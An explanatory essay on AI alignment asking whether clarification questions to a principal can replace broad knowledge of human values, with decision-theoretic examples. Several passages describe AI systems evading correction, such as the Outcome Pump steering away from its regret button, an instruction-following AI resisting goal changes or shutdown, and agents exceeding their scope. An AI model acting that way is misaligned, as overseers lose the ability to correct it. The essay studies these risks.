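# Can an AI Ask Its Principal Instead of Knowing Human Values?

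## Why might a narrow request require knowing all of human values?

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people want, but they disagree about how much a system has to understand to do that. Some take the ambitious view that an AI must share, or at least understand, human values as a whole. Others take the narrow view that it only has to carry out particular requests for particular people, much as a plumber can fix a sink without a theory of the good life. According to an old argument, the narrow aim is unstable because a powerful system can't safely fix the sink without knowing everything else people care about. A common reply is that the system can ask the person it works for.

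The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an AI acts and whose answers it treats as authoritative. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) counts users, system designers and companies as possible principals. *Clarification-seeking* means asking the principal what they want or will allow before acting.

Requests leave things out. If you ask a friend to get you coffee, they won't bring back raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, though you ruled out neither. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, use this example to argue that wants are always underspecified, and that a competent person copes by guessing well or knowing when to ask. Lawyers and economists have long dealt with the same gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people are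 routinely incomplete, because covering every contingency costs too much or depends on information nobody has yet. They expect any objective a designer writes for an AI to be incomplete too.

Today's AI agents do not fill the gaps reliably. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests with unstated constraints, such as privacy boundaries or accessibility needs, that the models could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. These were agents of early 2026, and better ones have come out since. The argument about human values is older than any of them and does not depend on agents being clumsy, and the problem it describes gets worse as agents become more capable.

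### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. You can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads on a fair coin triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. The pump has no mind and does not understand English.

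You hold up a photograph of your mother, let the pump's scanners match it to her body, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre of the building, which is the outcome you described.

Ruling out explosions doesn't fix the wish. In Yudkowsky's story, your mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could forbid that too, but each new rule covers only one judgment about one way to grant the wish, and the number of ways has no useful limit. A human rescuer doesn't need such a list, because blowing up the building would never occur to them, for the same reason that it doesn't occur to you to forbid it.

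The wish needs patches because it leaves out values. You wanted your mother alive, but you also wanted her unburned and not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would still rather keep the dog. You might also have to decide whether you would accept the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky uses such cases to show that a rescue can affect almost anything a person cares about, and that nobody can say beforehand which of their values they will need to judge it. On his account, human values are finite but numerous, and he therefore writes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

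The pump in the story has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers set the pump to steer away from any future in which the user presses the button. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you, so you never press it. A channel for complaints gives no protection when the machine is set to avoid the complaints themselves. Asking the principal for clarification at least happens before the explosion, but it too helps only if the machine does not work around the answer.

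### The argument in steps

Without the time machine, the argument has three premises and a conclusion. It can be called *the collapse argument* because it implies that narrow alignment collapses into ambitious alignment.

1. Plans have side effects: any plan that carries out a request in the real world also causes changes that were no part of the request.
2. A side effect can damage anything people value, and nobody can list in advance which values a given plan will touch.
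3. A strong planner will accept damage to whatever it has not been told to spare, whenever the damage helps with the task.
4. So a strong planner can serve even a narrow request safely only if it has the full range of human values to go by.

The first premise is hard to deny, and current agents illustrate it. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the developer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and started a local web server. It found the bug, and the extra activity did no harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers less lucky cases, in which a harmless but vague instruction leads an agent to exceed its proper scope, though no one acts with malice.

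The second premise depends on how much the agent can affect. An agent that can only rename files in one folder puts very few human values at risk. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's wording, since he thinks the problem gets worse for wishes that are longer-term or broader than a rescue.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which has some mathematical support. Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective includes only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this. In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's objective includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. If the agent's optimisation converges,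 every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, so it would not have finished optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The principal cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, so the total drops to about 14.1. If attributes can fall far below zero, the loss can grow without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it will, provided that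 pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

These results hold for an agent that optimises one fixed objective indefinitely, in a world where everything competes for the same resources. If the agent can instead hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on its objective is a real gain for the principal, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. They also show that a principal who keeps revising the objective while the agent works can end up better off, which is one reason to think that asking might defeat the collapse argument.

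How much would a designer have to spell out if nobody could revise anything? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises an objective about outcomes, which its designer fixed before the agent learned about that environment. For the result to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the objective must carry at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

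information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what the agent would deliver by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows with the number of bits needed to specify a single safe outcome. Any given safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p safe outcomes to fall back on. If p is one in a million, the list needs about a million entries. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

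This is as close as anyone has come to proving the conclusion of the collapse argument, but it falls short in two ways. First, the basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. This is plainly false of people, since someone who minds losing one dog will mind losing another. Marklund and colleagues have a second theorem in which the agent generalises perfectly within clusters of outcomes but never between them. They argue that the bound can stay enormous even so, but this is still a crude picture of how human preferences are related. Second, even if the agent needs an enormous amount of information about someone's preferences, it may not need all of it.

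The bound does not apply to weaker agents. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently constrained agent can improve on doing nothing with only a modest amount of information about preferences. The collapse argument therefore applies to strong planners, and anyone who uses it about a given system needs to explain how strong that system is. They name querying the designer as one way to avoid fixing the objective up front, but leave open how much it would help.

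### Paint all cars pink

Nine years after the burning building, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the explanatory site Arbital, came at the matter from the engineering side. A task-based AGI is a hypothetical general AI that carries out short-term goals which its users give it and does not pursue long-range plans of its own. The sample order is to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A system that could safely take this order would have to respect a good many conditions that the order leaves out:

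- It must work out what the goal is. Shown a picture of a pink car through a webcam, it should not conclude that the user wants more pink pixels in front of the webcam. White paint under pink light does not count either.
- It must do *only* that. It should not paint everything that might conceivably be a car, fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so.
- It must not shoot or run over people who stand between it and a car, and must not use poisonous paint because the poisonous paint is cheaper.
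- It must have an abort button that also halts anything it has set in motion, such as self-replicating machines.
- It should take no more resources than the job needs, and should check with the user before it develops new technology or acquires new resources.

Yudkowsky calls the list preliminary, and it is easy to see why. Nothing on it concerns whether the owners want pink cars.

Only some of these conditions, such as sparing bystanders, look like human values in the ordinary sense. Stopping when the job is done looks more like a limit on effort, which one might hope to build in without any theory of what people care about. Yudkowsky has a similar hope for "low impact": perhaps a machine can recognise a *big* change more easily than a *bad* one, and can then avoid big changes or check them with the user. Yudkowsky also warns that an agent might freeze everything in place to keep its impact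 down, or edit people's brains so that nobody notices the new paint. A deeper worry is that any measure of size has to count some changes and ignore others. If size meant the amount of matter moved, a shift in the weather would count as far bigger than a person's death. Still, Yudkowsky had drawn up a research agenda for safe narrow tasks by 2016, which suggests that the line about "an entire human morality" was not meant as the last word.

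In a comment on the same page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone must list the conditions one by one. An AI could treat the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. In his view, it could learn the long list of conditions this way, because the user would weigh most of them when approving or rejecting a step.

### Following intent

Joe Rogero argues in *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, that an AI would still face this problem if it followed what its principal *meant* rather than the literal request. His post is about AIs that follow their developers' intent. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the AI has to settle each ambiguity by its own judgment or ask a human. If it uses its own judgment, it needs to know how its developers would answer questions like "how far?" and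 "at what cost?". Instructions also conflict, and the AI must then weigh them as its developers would, even in cases the developers have never faced. It also has to notice when a developer asks for something whose consequences they would hate.

Rogero argues that if these demands are strict enough, an AI that meets them is carrying out something like its developers' *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. If the demands are any looser, the AI at some point does something nobody wanted. Every version of near-perfect intent alignment that Rogero can think of either becomes full value alignment or fails.

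Rogero presents this as a confusion and invites correction. The weak step is from knowing some of the developers' values to knowing all of them. Rogero makes a good case that an AI cannot follow instructions without *some* model of what its developers care about, but gives much less reason to think the model must keep growing until it covers everything. Human assistants do tolerable work with a partial picture of their employers, and somebody who asks for a report by Friday has a definite intention, whatever the state of their deeper values. Rogero would answer that such assistants are not much smarter than their employers, and expects the breakdown by the time an AI can do alignment research better than the best humans. That forecast about powerful systems could be right, but it does not show that the idea of following intent is incoherent.

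### Three ways to know what someone values

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "knowing", which can mean at least three things here.

Knowing human values can mean prediction, which is having a model of what people care about that is good enough to forecast their judgments. When such a model covers most of the matters an action could affect, and not only the task in hand, it amounts to *broad value knowledge*. A successful fraudster has a good deal of it. Knowing human values can also mean motivation, which is having those values as one's own goal. A carer on the first day of a job may want only the patient's good and have no idea that the patient hates being woken for tea. Finally, it can mean access, which is the ability to find out by asking. A hotel porter who knows nothing about a guest can still ask which bag is fragile.

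Yudkowsky added a preface to the 2007 essay in May 2024 to stress the difference between the first two, because readers had begun to cite the essay as a failed prediction that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. He replies that the essay was about how much information those values contain, and so how much one would have to get an AI to *want*. People still dispute whether predicting values was ever the hard part.

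The third premise of the collapse argument is also about goals. A planner might predict that you would grieve for the dog and sacrifice it anyway, if its objective gave the dog no weight. The reply that an AI can ask therefore assumes that the AI already aims at what its principal wants and treats the principal's answers as settling what that is. If it does, access to the principal could replace the complete set of values that the collapse argument requires, because the AI could ask about each value when a plan might affect it.

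But someone has to raise the question. You would have vetoed the exploding gas main immediately if the pump could have asked you about it. An agent that doesn't know people care about old music has no reason to mention that its plan will destroy the last copies of a fugue, and a principal who has never heard of the plan can't object to it. This leaves open how well an AI must already be able to predict what its principal would object to before asking can work.

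## How is asking supposed to replace knowing?

People who reply to the collapse argument accept that a request leaves most of what matters unsaid. They deny that the AI needs the missing part in advance, because it can ask. Alignment researchers have made this reply in several forms since 2016, and they disagree about how much the AI must know before it starts asking. It helps to separate three claims:

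- *The strong claim:* an AI needs no knowledge of human values, because it can learn whatever is relevant by asking.
- *The middle claim:* an AI needs some knowledge of human values, but far less than the full range, and can ask about the rest.
- *The weak claim:* asking makes the gaps in an AI's value knowledge less costly, however much of that knowledge it turns out to need.

The collapse argument concludes that an AI needs to know the full range of human values. The strong and middle claims each contradict this, but the weak claim does not, because an AI might have to know nearly everything people care about and still do a little better by asking about the rest.

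### Questions during the task

Yudkowsky himself offered an early version of the reply. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (2016) compares an AI that carries out limited orders, which it also calls a genie, with a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. One advantage of the genie is that it can question its user before and during the task. Another is that its designers might find it simpler to explain a task, such as curing cancer without killing the patient or causing other side effects, than to explain everything people value. The page describes this gain as only a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

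The page also attaches a condition. Asking helps if an ambiguous situation arises and "is successfully identified as ambiguous."

A program can easily identify some ambiguities without knowing anything about values. Yudkowsky describes a program that learns from photographs of camouflaged tanks and of empty forests. All the tank photographs happen to have been taken on sunny days, and all the forest photographs on cloudy ones. The user might have meant tanks, sunny days or bright pixels, since all three fit the data. Brightness is the simplest hypothesis, but a careful program would compare hypotheses, notice that the other two also fit, and ask which one the user meant.

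The burning building is a harder case. The Outcome Pump's target, your mother's distance from the centre of the building, was precise and unambiguous, and the explosion met it. The machine should have asked first because the explosion would kill her, but it could treat that as a reason to ask only if it already had some idea that you would mind. So for side effects, an AI needs some knowledge of human values just to meet Yudkowsky's condition.

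His idea of low impact relies less on spotting ambiguity. In the discussion under Arbital's page, he describes a genie that avoids needless effects of every kind and tells the user about the large ones it still expects. It would avoid some harmless things and ask some pointless questions, but it would not have to predict which effects the user would regard as harm. He suggests such a genie could make you a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than this genie at over 50%. The genie still needs enough sense of what people care about to tell which effects are large, so his proposal reduces the need to know human values but does not remove it.

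Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how well they understand what people want. The AI at the bottom has no understanding of human intentions. If you tell it to cure a cancer, it may propose to remove the cancer in a way that kills the patient, and you have to veto the plan. A slightly better AI knows that human health matters in general, so it plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts and needs fewer rounds of questions to reach a plan you would accept. The next AI up also has a model of what you believe, so it can warn you when it expects a plan to turn out differently from what you expect. Further up, the AI has a psychological model of your preferences and can notice that new information might change your mind. At the top, it does what you would have told it to do if you were as smart as it is.

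Only the AI at the bottom of the ladder fits the strong claim. It might work in principle, but somebody would have to vet every potential impact of every plan and catch all the fatal ones. Each step up replaces some of that vetting with knowledge.

The intermediate steps carry their own danger, which Arbital calls the Valley of Dangerous Complacency. Suppose the AI understands its user so well that the user stops checking its plans. If it is right 99% of the time, one plan in a hundred is wrong and nobody checks it. Arbital suggests that skipping the check would require accuracy closer to 99.999999%, or one error in a hundred million. This is a problem for the middle claim, because an AI with a fair amount of value knowledge may be the kind whose questions people answer least carefully.

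### Predicting the answer

In his comments on Yudkowsky's pink-car problems, Christiano wanted the AI to learn most of what Yudkowsky hoped to build in, including how to avoid huge side effects. Yudkowsky did not expect this to be easy to learn and preferred that designers solve the problem themselves. Christiano thought that was an odd place to start. He would first set everything up as a learning problem, then look for the parts that learning handles badly.

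In a longer argument under Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, Christiano explained how far learning might replace asking. Suppose somebody has built a genie that is safe as long as it consults a human. A "pseudo-genie" would consult the human only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what the human would have said. Christiano argued that the pseudo-genie can fail catastrophically only if it predicts inaccurately or if the original genie would have failed too. He saw a large practical benefit, because a genie that had to consult a human on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become unworkable.

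Christiano therefore rejected the strong claim. He doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting its user about as well as the pseudo-genie does. Even an order to do no harm requires a prediction of what the user would call harm. But he thought a crude model would be enough to prevent disasters. An AI can predict that you won't give an order that gets you killed without having a full model of human values. Christiano expected that a classifier trained to flag any instruction with a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection would catch most of the instructions people object to. Because of the remaining errors, the AI would sometimes do things people didn't quite want, which he considered regrettable but no worse than other mistakes. So he defended the middle claim, but relied mostly on prediction where Yudkowsky relied on questions.

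Yudkowsky mostly accepted the logic of the pseudo-genie, but he expected its predictions to fail at the most critical moments. For example, suppose a human can look into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" for each, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human finds the mistake absurd, although the guess was reasonable given the AI's data. Yudkowsky saw the possibility of such surprises as the reason to keep humans involved.

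He also imagined an important remark that a person would make in about one of every hundred rounds of instructions. The best prediction for any given round is that they won't make it, so a system that always acts on the best prediction will be right 99% of the time and will never receive the remark. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to point out that a good enough predictor would register so long a silence as improbable, but a system that models only part of human behaviour might not.

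The two men agreed that a perfect prediction of the answer is as good as the answer, but disagreed about how well the AIs that people ought to build would predict human beings. Neither could settle the question in 2016.

### The well-meaning assistant

In 2021 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong defended something close to the collapse argument when he argued that nobody can first make a powerful AI safe in general and then add human values. A safe AI has no large or dangerous impact, and human values determine which impacts count as large or dangerous. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so an AI that judged impact by mass displaced might do it to correct the orbits. By the same reasoning, an AI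 would need human values to decide when to ask.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this showed only that a safe AI must contain *some* information about human values. He thought this a very weak conclusion, since GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, already contained plenty and was far from superintelligent. He saw no reason designers had to build in all of human values. The AI could instead do what a well-motivated human would do when working for somebody else.

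Armstrong offered a difficult case in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two advanced AI designs is deployed, and that either will put the world in an unprecedented situation. Shah answered that the AI should behave like a good personal assistant. It should tell the human about both possibilities, give them true, useful information about the consequences, and ask which they prefer. If the answer would depend on the order of the questions, it should ask how they want to be asked. If that fails too, it can pick at random or take some average. If there is no time to get an answer, it should act on its best guess of what they would prefer.

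Shah did not expect to need the later steps often. When people describe a very competent AI that fails because it lacks some human value, he generally finds that the case is unlikely, that the AI could defer to a human, or that the stakes are low. He later added that laws and norms could cover some cases.

This states the middle claim clearly, but it ends with the AI relying on its best guess. An AI that can't get an answer is only as safe as that guess, and the quality of the guess depends on what the AI already knows about human values. Shah assumed without argument that such emergencies would be rare, an assumption that matters more the less the AI knows.

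Another commenter pointed out that principals may not know their own values, which exposes them to threats. If a blackmailer threatens to create simulated people and torture them, he has less leverage over you if you are certain that suffering does not outweigh every other good, because you could use the resources he demands to create happy people instead. If you are unsure, your AI can't settle the question by asking you. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values could help against such risks in a way that merely trying to do what the principal wants does not.

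Steven Byrnes, who took a position close to Shah's in the same discussion, argued that an AI could need "some" human values without needing "all" of them. An AI that watched a lot of YouTube videos could form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial behavior. Its designers would then have to motivate it to behave only in those ways. More complicated norms would require more videos, but motivating the AI to follow them would be no harder. Capturing one person's exact preferences, including quirks and borderline cases, would take far more work. Byrnes's AI could make a cup of tea, but if it faced a trolley problem, where each option harms somebody, it would do nothing and leave the choice to its supervisor.

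Armstrong did not think making the tea was so easy. He argued that to work out which trade-offs are acceptable, the AI would need to know so much about human preferences that very little would be left to add. Byrnes's answer depends on separating what the AI has to know from what its designers have to do. His AI knows a great deal about common norms, and its designers need only a little effort to get it to care about them. This makes his version of the middle claim easier to believe than one in which the AI knows only a little, but it also leaves the AI less to learn by asking.

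### "Do what I mean and check"

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who came from cognitive neuroscience, argues in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023) that developers should make an AI's main goal to do what a particular person means by what they say ("DWIM" stands for "do what I mean"). The AI would infer the meaning from its knowledge of human language. It would check with the person when it expects consequences beyond a threshold they have set, or when it has conflicting models of what they might have meant. Herd contrasts this with systems that infer human values from behaviour and act on them. He would rather people worked out what they want for themselves, and he expects smarter AIs to be better at recognising their own uncertainty.

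By 2024 he was calling the idea "do what I mean and check". He models the AI on a good employee. When the employee is asked to prepare some reports for the first time, they repeat back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. Even if they are quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a holiday, they don't clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking. When they are told to set up a European division, they bring plans to the boss before committing to any, because each plan would open some opportunities and close others.

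Herd held that this takes only the rough knowledge of what people mean that language models already have, not mastery of ethics. The claim is attractive because knowing what a sentence means seems much easier than knowing what is good. But some of the difficulty returns when the AI has to decide which consequences are big enough to check about first. Like an employee, it needs a sense of which consequences its boss would consider big.

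Herd reassessed the idea in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He now thought it harder than he had first believed, though still probably easier than giving an AI the right values, and more likely to be what developers try. One problem he describes is that an AI trained to fulfil its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction, since an AI told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody gives it a new goal. Such an AI would also have little reason to ask a question whose answer might be "stop". Herd suggests ranking its goals, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third, but admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. He also worries about how an AI would know that an instruction comes from its real principal, about foolish or malicious principals, and about what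 happens when developers train for obedience and refusal at the same time.

The refusals led Herd to make some concessions. A commenter argued that an AI must understand human values to weigh the harm its user's requests might do to other people. Herd agreed that thinking through possible harms takes "at least a pretty good grasp on human values", which is much more than a rough knowledge of what people mean. He added that language models have such a grasp. He had assumed that developers would try to put instructions ahead of the AI's own moral judgment, but he accepted that they might try a mix of the two.

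### Room for error

Another reader of the 2025 post made an objection much like Rogero's. We want an AI to do what we mean, and what we mean depends on our values. An AI that understood those values perfectly and was motivated to act on them would behave exactly as if they were its own. Perfect instruction-following may therefore be the same as value alignment.

A third participant doubted that "perfect" describes only one kind of behaviour. If someone smokes but keeps trying to quit, either the smoking or the attempts to quit could be the mistake, depending on what they really want. No single policy fits every reasonable interpretation of that person's behaviour. To show how widely interpretations can differ, the participant suggested that an AI asked to fetch coffee might, with enough initiative, rearrange your life so that you sleep better and no longer want any.

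Herd conceded that following instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values. But he argued that an AI that follows instructions tolerates far more error than one that acts on its own values, because the principal can specify as much as they like and the AI can ask for clarification as much as it thinks it needs to. The principal could also tell the AI to always check before doing anything they might hate.

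Taken alone, this reply supports the weak claim. It gives a good reason to think that mistakes about values do less harm when the AI can ask, but it doesn't show how few values the AI could get by with. An AI that asks only as much as it thinks it needs to won't ask about a harm it doesn't suspect, which is Yudkowsky's condition again. The standing order has the same weakness, since the AI has to predict what you might hate before it can check with you. Herd's argument works best for errors that the AI half expects, and for those that people can notice and undo.

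The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that if an AI optimises the long-term future hard enough for slightly wrong values, the result will be roughly worthless to humans, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. For an AI that follows instructions, he thinks the most important motives are those that make it reject "rogue" actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. These motives apply to the action itself rather than its distant results, and they only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture.

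Carlsmith challenges the third premise of the collapse argument, that a strong planner will sacrifice whatever its instructions fail to protect. He admits that an AI with some long-term goals might still look for a harmful plan that its scruples permit. An AI could also destroy the last copies of a fugue without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown, and its principal could still correct the AI but could not recover the music.

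## How can an agent tell which questions are worth asking?

Shah's well-meaning assistant asks its principal about the choices that matter. In a follow-up to their exchange, Armstrong replied that the assistant would first have to know which choices those are. He imagined an AI asking "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually a pointless formality, but it is vitally important if a cat is stuck between the machine and the wall. The words and the movement are the same in both cases, and the question matters only because people care what happens to cats.

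A robot could ask about every movement, but its principal would soon stop listening. If it asks less often, it needs some way to pick out the questions that matter. Armstrong doubted that an AI could do this unless it already knew human preferences. Decision theory gives a way to check how much it would need to know.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by getting an answer before acting than by acting now. Suppose moving six centimetres gains g if harmless and loses L if harmful. The robot puts the probability of harm at p, and staying put is worth 0.

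If the robot can't ask, it moves only if the average value of moving, (1 − p)g − pL, is above zero. If it can ask and gets a true answer, it moves only when the move is harmless, so it gains (1 − p)g on average.

What the answer adds depends on what the robot would have done without it. A robot that was going to move avoids an average loss of pL. A robot that was going to stay put picks up an average gain of (1 − p)g that it would have missed. Because the robot would have chosen the better of its two options anyway, the answer is worth the smaller of these amounts:

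value of a true answer = min(pL, (1 − p)g)

The robot should ask if this is greater than the burden the question places on the principal's time and attention. Let g be 1, and let that burden be 0.2.

| What the robot believes | p | L | pL | (1 − p)g | Value of the answer | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is almost certainly no cat | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | No |
| There may be a cat, and cats matter | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
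| There may be a cat, and cats hardly matter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.03 | No |

The robot in the last row suspects a cat just as strongly as the one above it, but it doesn't know that cats matter. It expects to gain 0.67 by moving, so it moves without asking. If the true loss is 100, moving is worth −29.3 on average. A true answer would have raised the average to 0.7, so the robot valued the question at 0.03 when it was worth 30.

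With L at 0.1, the answer is never worth more than about 0.09, whatever the value of p, so this robot stays silent however unsure it is about the cat. Herd expects smarter AIs to be better at recognising their own uncertainty, but an AI that judges its uncertainty perfectly can still fail to ask if it is wrong about what is at stake.

### How good does the estimate have to be?

Armstrong's objection is therefore partly right, because deciding whether to ask requires an estimate of the stakes. But the estimate can be very rough. When the chance of a cat is 0.3, the robot asks if it estimates L to be above about 0.67. It would still ask if it thought a cat mattered no more than the errand, even though that estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

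A robot can be vague about how bad likely harms would be, but it needs a fairly good estimate for unlikely ones. At a probability of 0.01, the robot asks only if it estimates that L is above 20, so it won't ask if it underestimates the true value of 100 by a factor of five or more.

Doubt about values also helps in a way that doubt about the cat does not, because the robot can see that a question is worth asking without knowing that cats matter. It only has to take the possibility seriously. Suppose the robot in the last row is 99% sure that cats hardly matter but allows a 1% chance that harming one would be a loss of 100. Its average estimate of L is then about 1.1, so the answer is worth 0.33 and the robot asks.

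*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) has much the same structure. The robot in that model can act, switch itself off or let a human decide, and switching off is worth 0, as staying put is here. The robot has an incentive to let the human decide if the human is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. If the robot were certain, it would learn nothing from the human's decision.

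The example also shows that asking can help in two ways, by preventing harm or by letting the robot finish its errand. In the second row of the table, a robot that couldn't ask would have stayed put because moving looked far too risky. The cat would have been safe anyway, and the answer only lets the robot finish the errand. With L at 100, a question protects the cat only when the probability of harm is between 0.002 and about 0.01. Below that range the question isn't worth asking, and above it the robot would have stayed put anyway. So for most probabilities of harm, the robot avoids hurting the cat because it knows the stakes, and asking helps it complete the errand. This assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which would not be true of a self-driving car in the fast lane.

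### From spies to software agents

The concept of value of information comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated it with a construction company that bids for a contract and considers how much to pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The spy's report is worth something only if the company doesn't already know that bid and might change its own after learning it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had worked on similar problems a few years earlier.

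The cat example has two actions and two possible answers, but the same method works for any number. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. The agent starts with a list of things the user might want and a probability for each. For each question it could ask, it updates its probabilities as if it had heard each possible answer and finds the best action in each case. The question's value is the average value of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the value of the best action the agent could take now. If the value of the best question outweighs the burden of asking it, the agent asks it and repeats the process, and otherwise it acts.

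If asking uses no time or other resources, getting an answer can't make a rational agent worse off on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates this well-known result with two conditions. The question must change only what the agent believes, and the agent must be able to change its action in response. At worst, the agent ignores the answer and does what it would have done anyway. An agent with accurate beliefs therefore needs a reason not to ask, usually that asking uses time or other resources.

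Planning a whole series of questions is much harder than choosing one. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) notes that the best plan is intractable to compute in general, so most methods look only one step ahead. These methods can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a cat and a dog each have an even chance of being in the robot's way, and each animal's owner knows only where their own pet is. If the cat's owner says that the cat is elsewhere, the robot still won't risk hitting the dog. Neither answer alone would change what the robot does, so a robot that looks one step ahead values each at zero and asks neither owner. The two answers together would be worth 0.25, so asking both questions is well worthwhile if each reduces the robot's payoff by 0.05. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is short-sighted in this way.

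### Asking for the most information

An agent can also rank questions without considering the stakes, by using *information gain*, which is how much it expects the answer to a question to reduce its uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure for experiments in 1956. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to score an agent's questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

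Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give a clear account of how this can work. They call a request ambiguous if something could satisfy every stated requirement and still not be what the person wants. For example, a user might ask for a function that searches for an item in a list. The function could return the item's position or just report whether the item is there, and the request doesn't mention what should happen if the item appears twice. Their method gives a language model the following procedure:

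1. Write a varied sample of solutions that fit the request so far.
2. Write several questions that might tell the solutions apart.
3. Work out the answer to each question for each solution.
4. Ask the question that splits the sample most evenly.
5. Add the person's answer to the request and start again.

A question that splits the possible solutions evenly is best because it rules out the most on average. Information theorists measure the gain in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If there are 20 equally likely solutions, a question that divides them ten and ten yields one bit, while one that divides them nineteen and one yields about 0.29 bits because the answer usually rules out only one solution.

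The method treats all the remaining solutions as equally likely, even if the model considers some of them much more natural. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose this because a model's idea of what people usually want may not fit the person asking. It helped in their test, a guessing game where the model had to identify an animal and received up to 10 points for how highly it ranked the right one. After ten questions, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, averaged 6.2 points when it treated the possibilities as equally likely, 4.1 when it used its own probabilities, and 4.9 when it simply asked whatever it thought would be most informative.

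The researchers also tried the method on 48 short programming problems, with test cases as the questions and a reference program supplying the answers. Before any questions, about 44% of GPT-3.5's programs passed a set of hidden tests. After four yes-or-no questions, this rose to 85.6% with the method and 70.8% without it. The newer GPT-4o-mini reached 81.5% with it and 79.6% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that more capable models generally gained less, although Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, still gained almost nine percentage points. All of these models are old now, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for how much today's models would gain.

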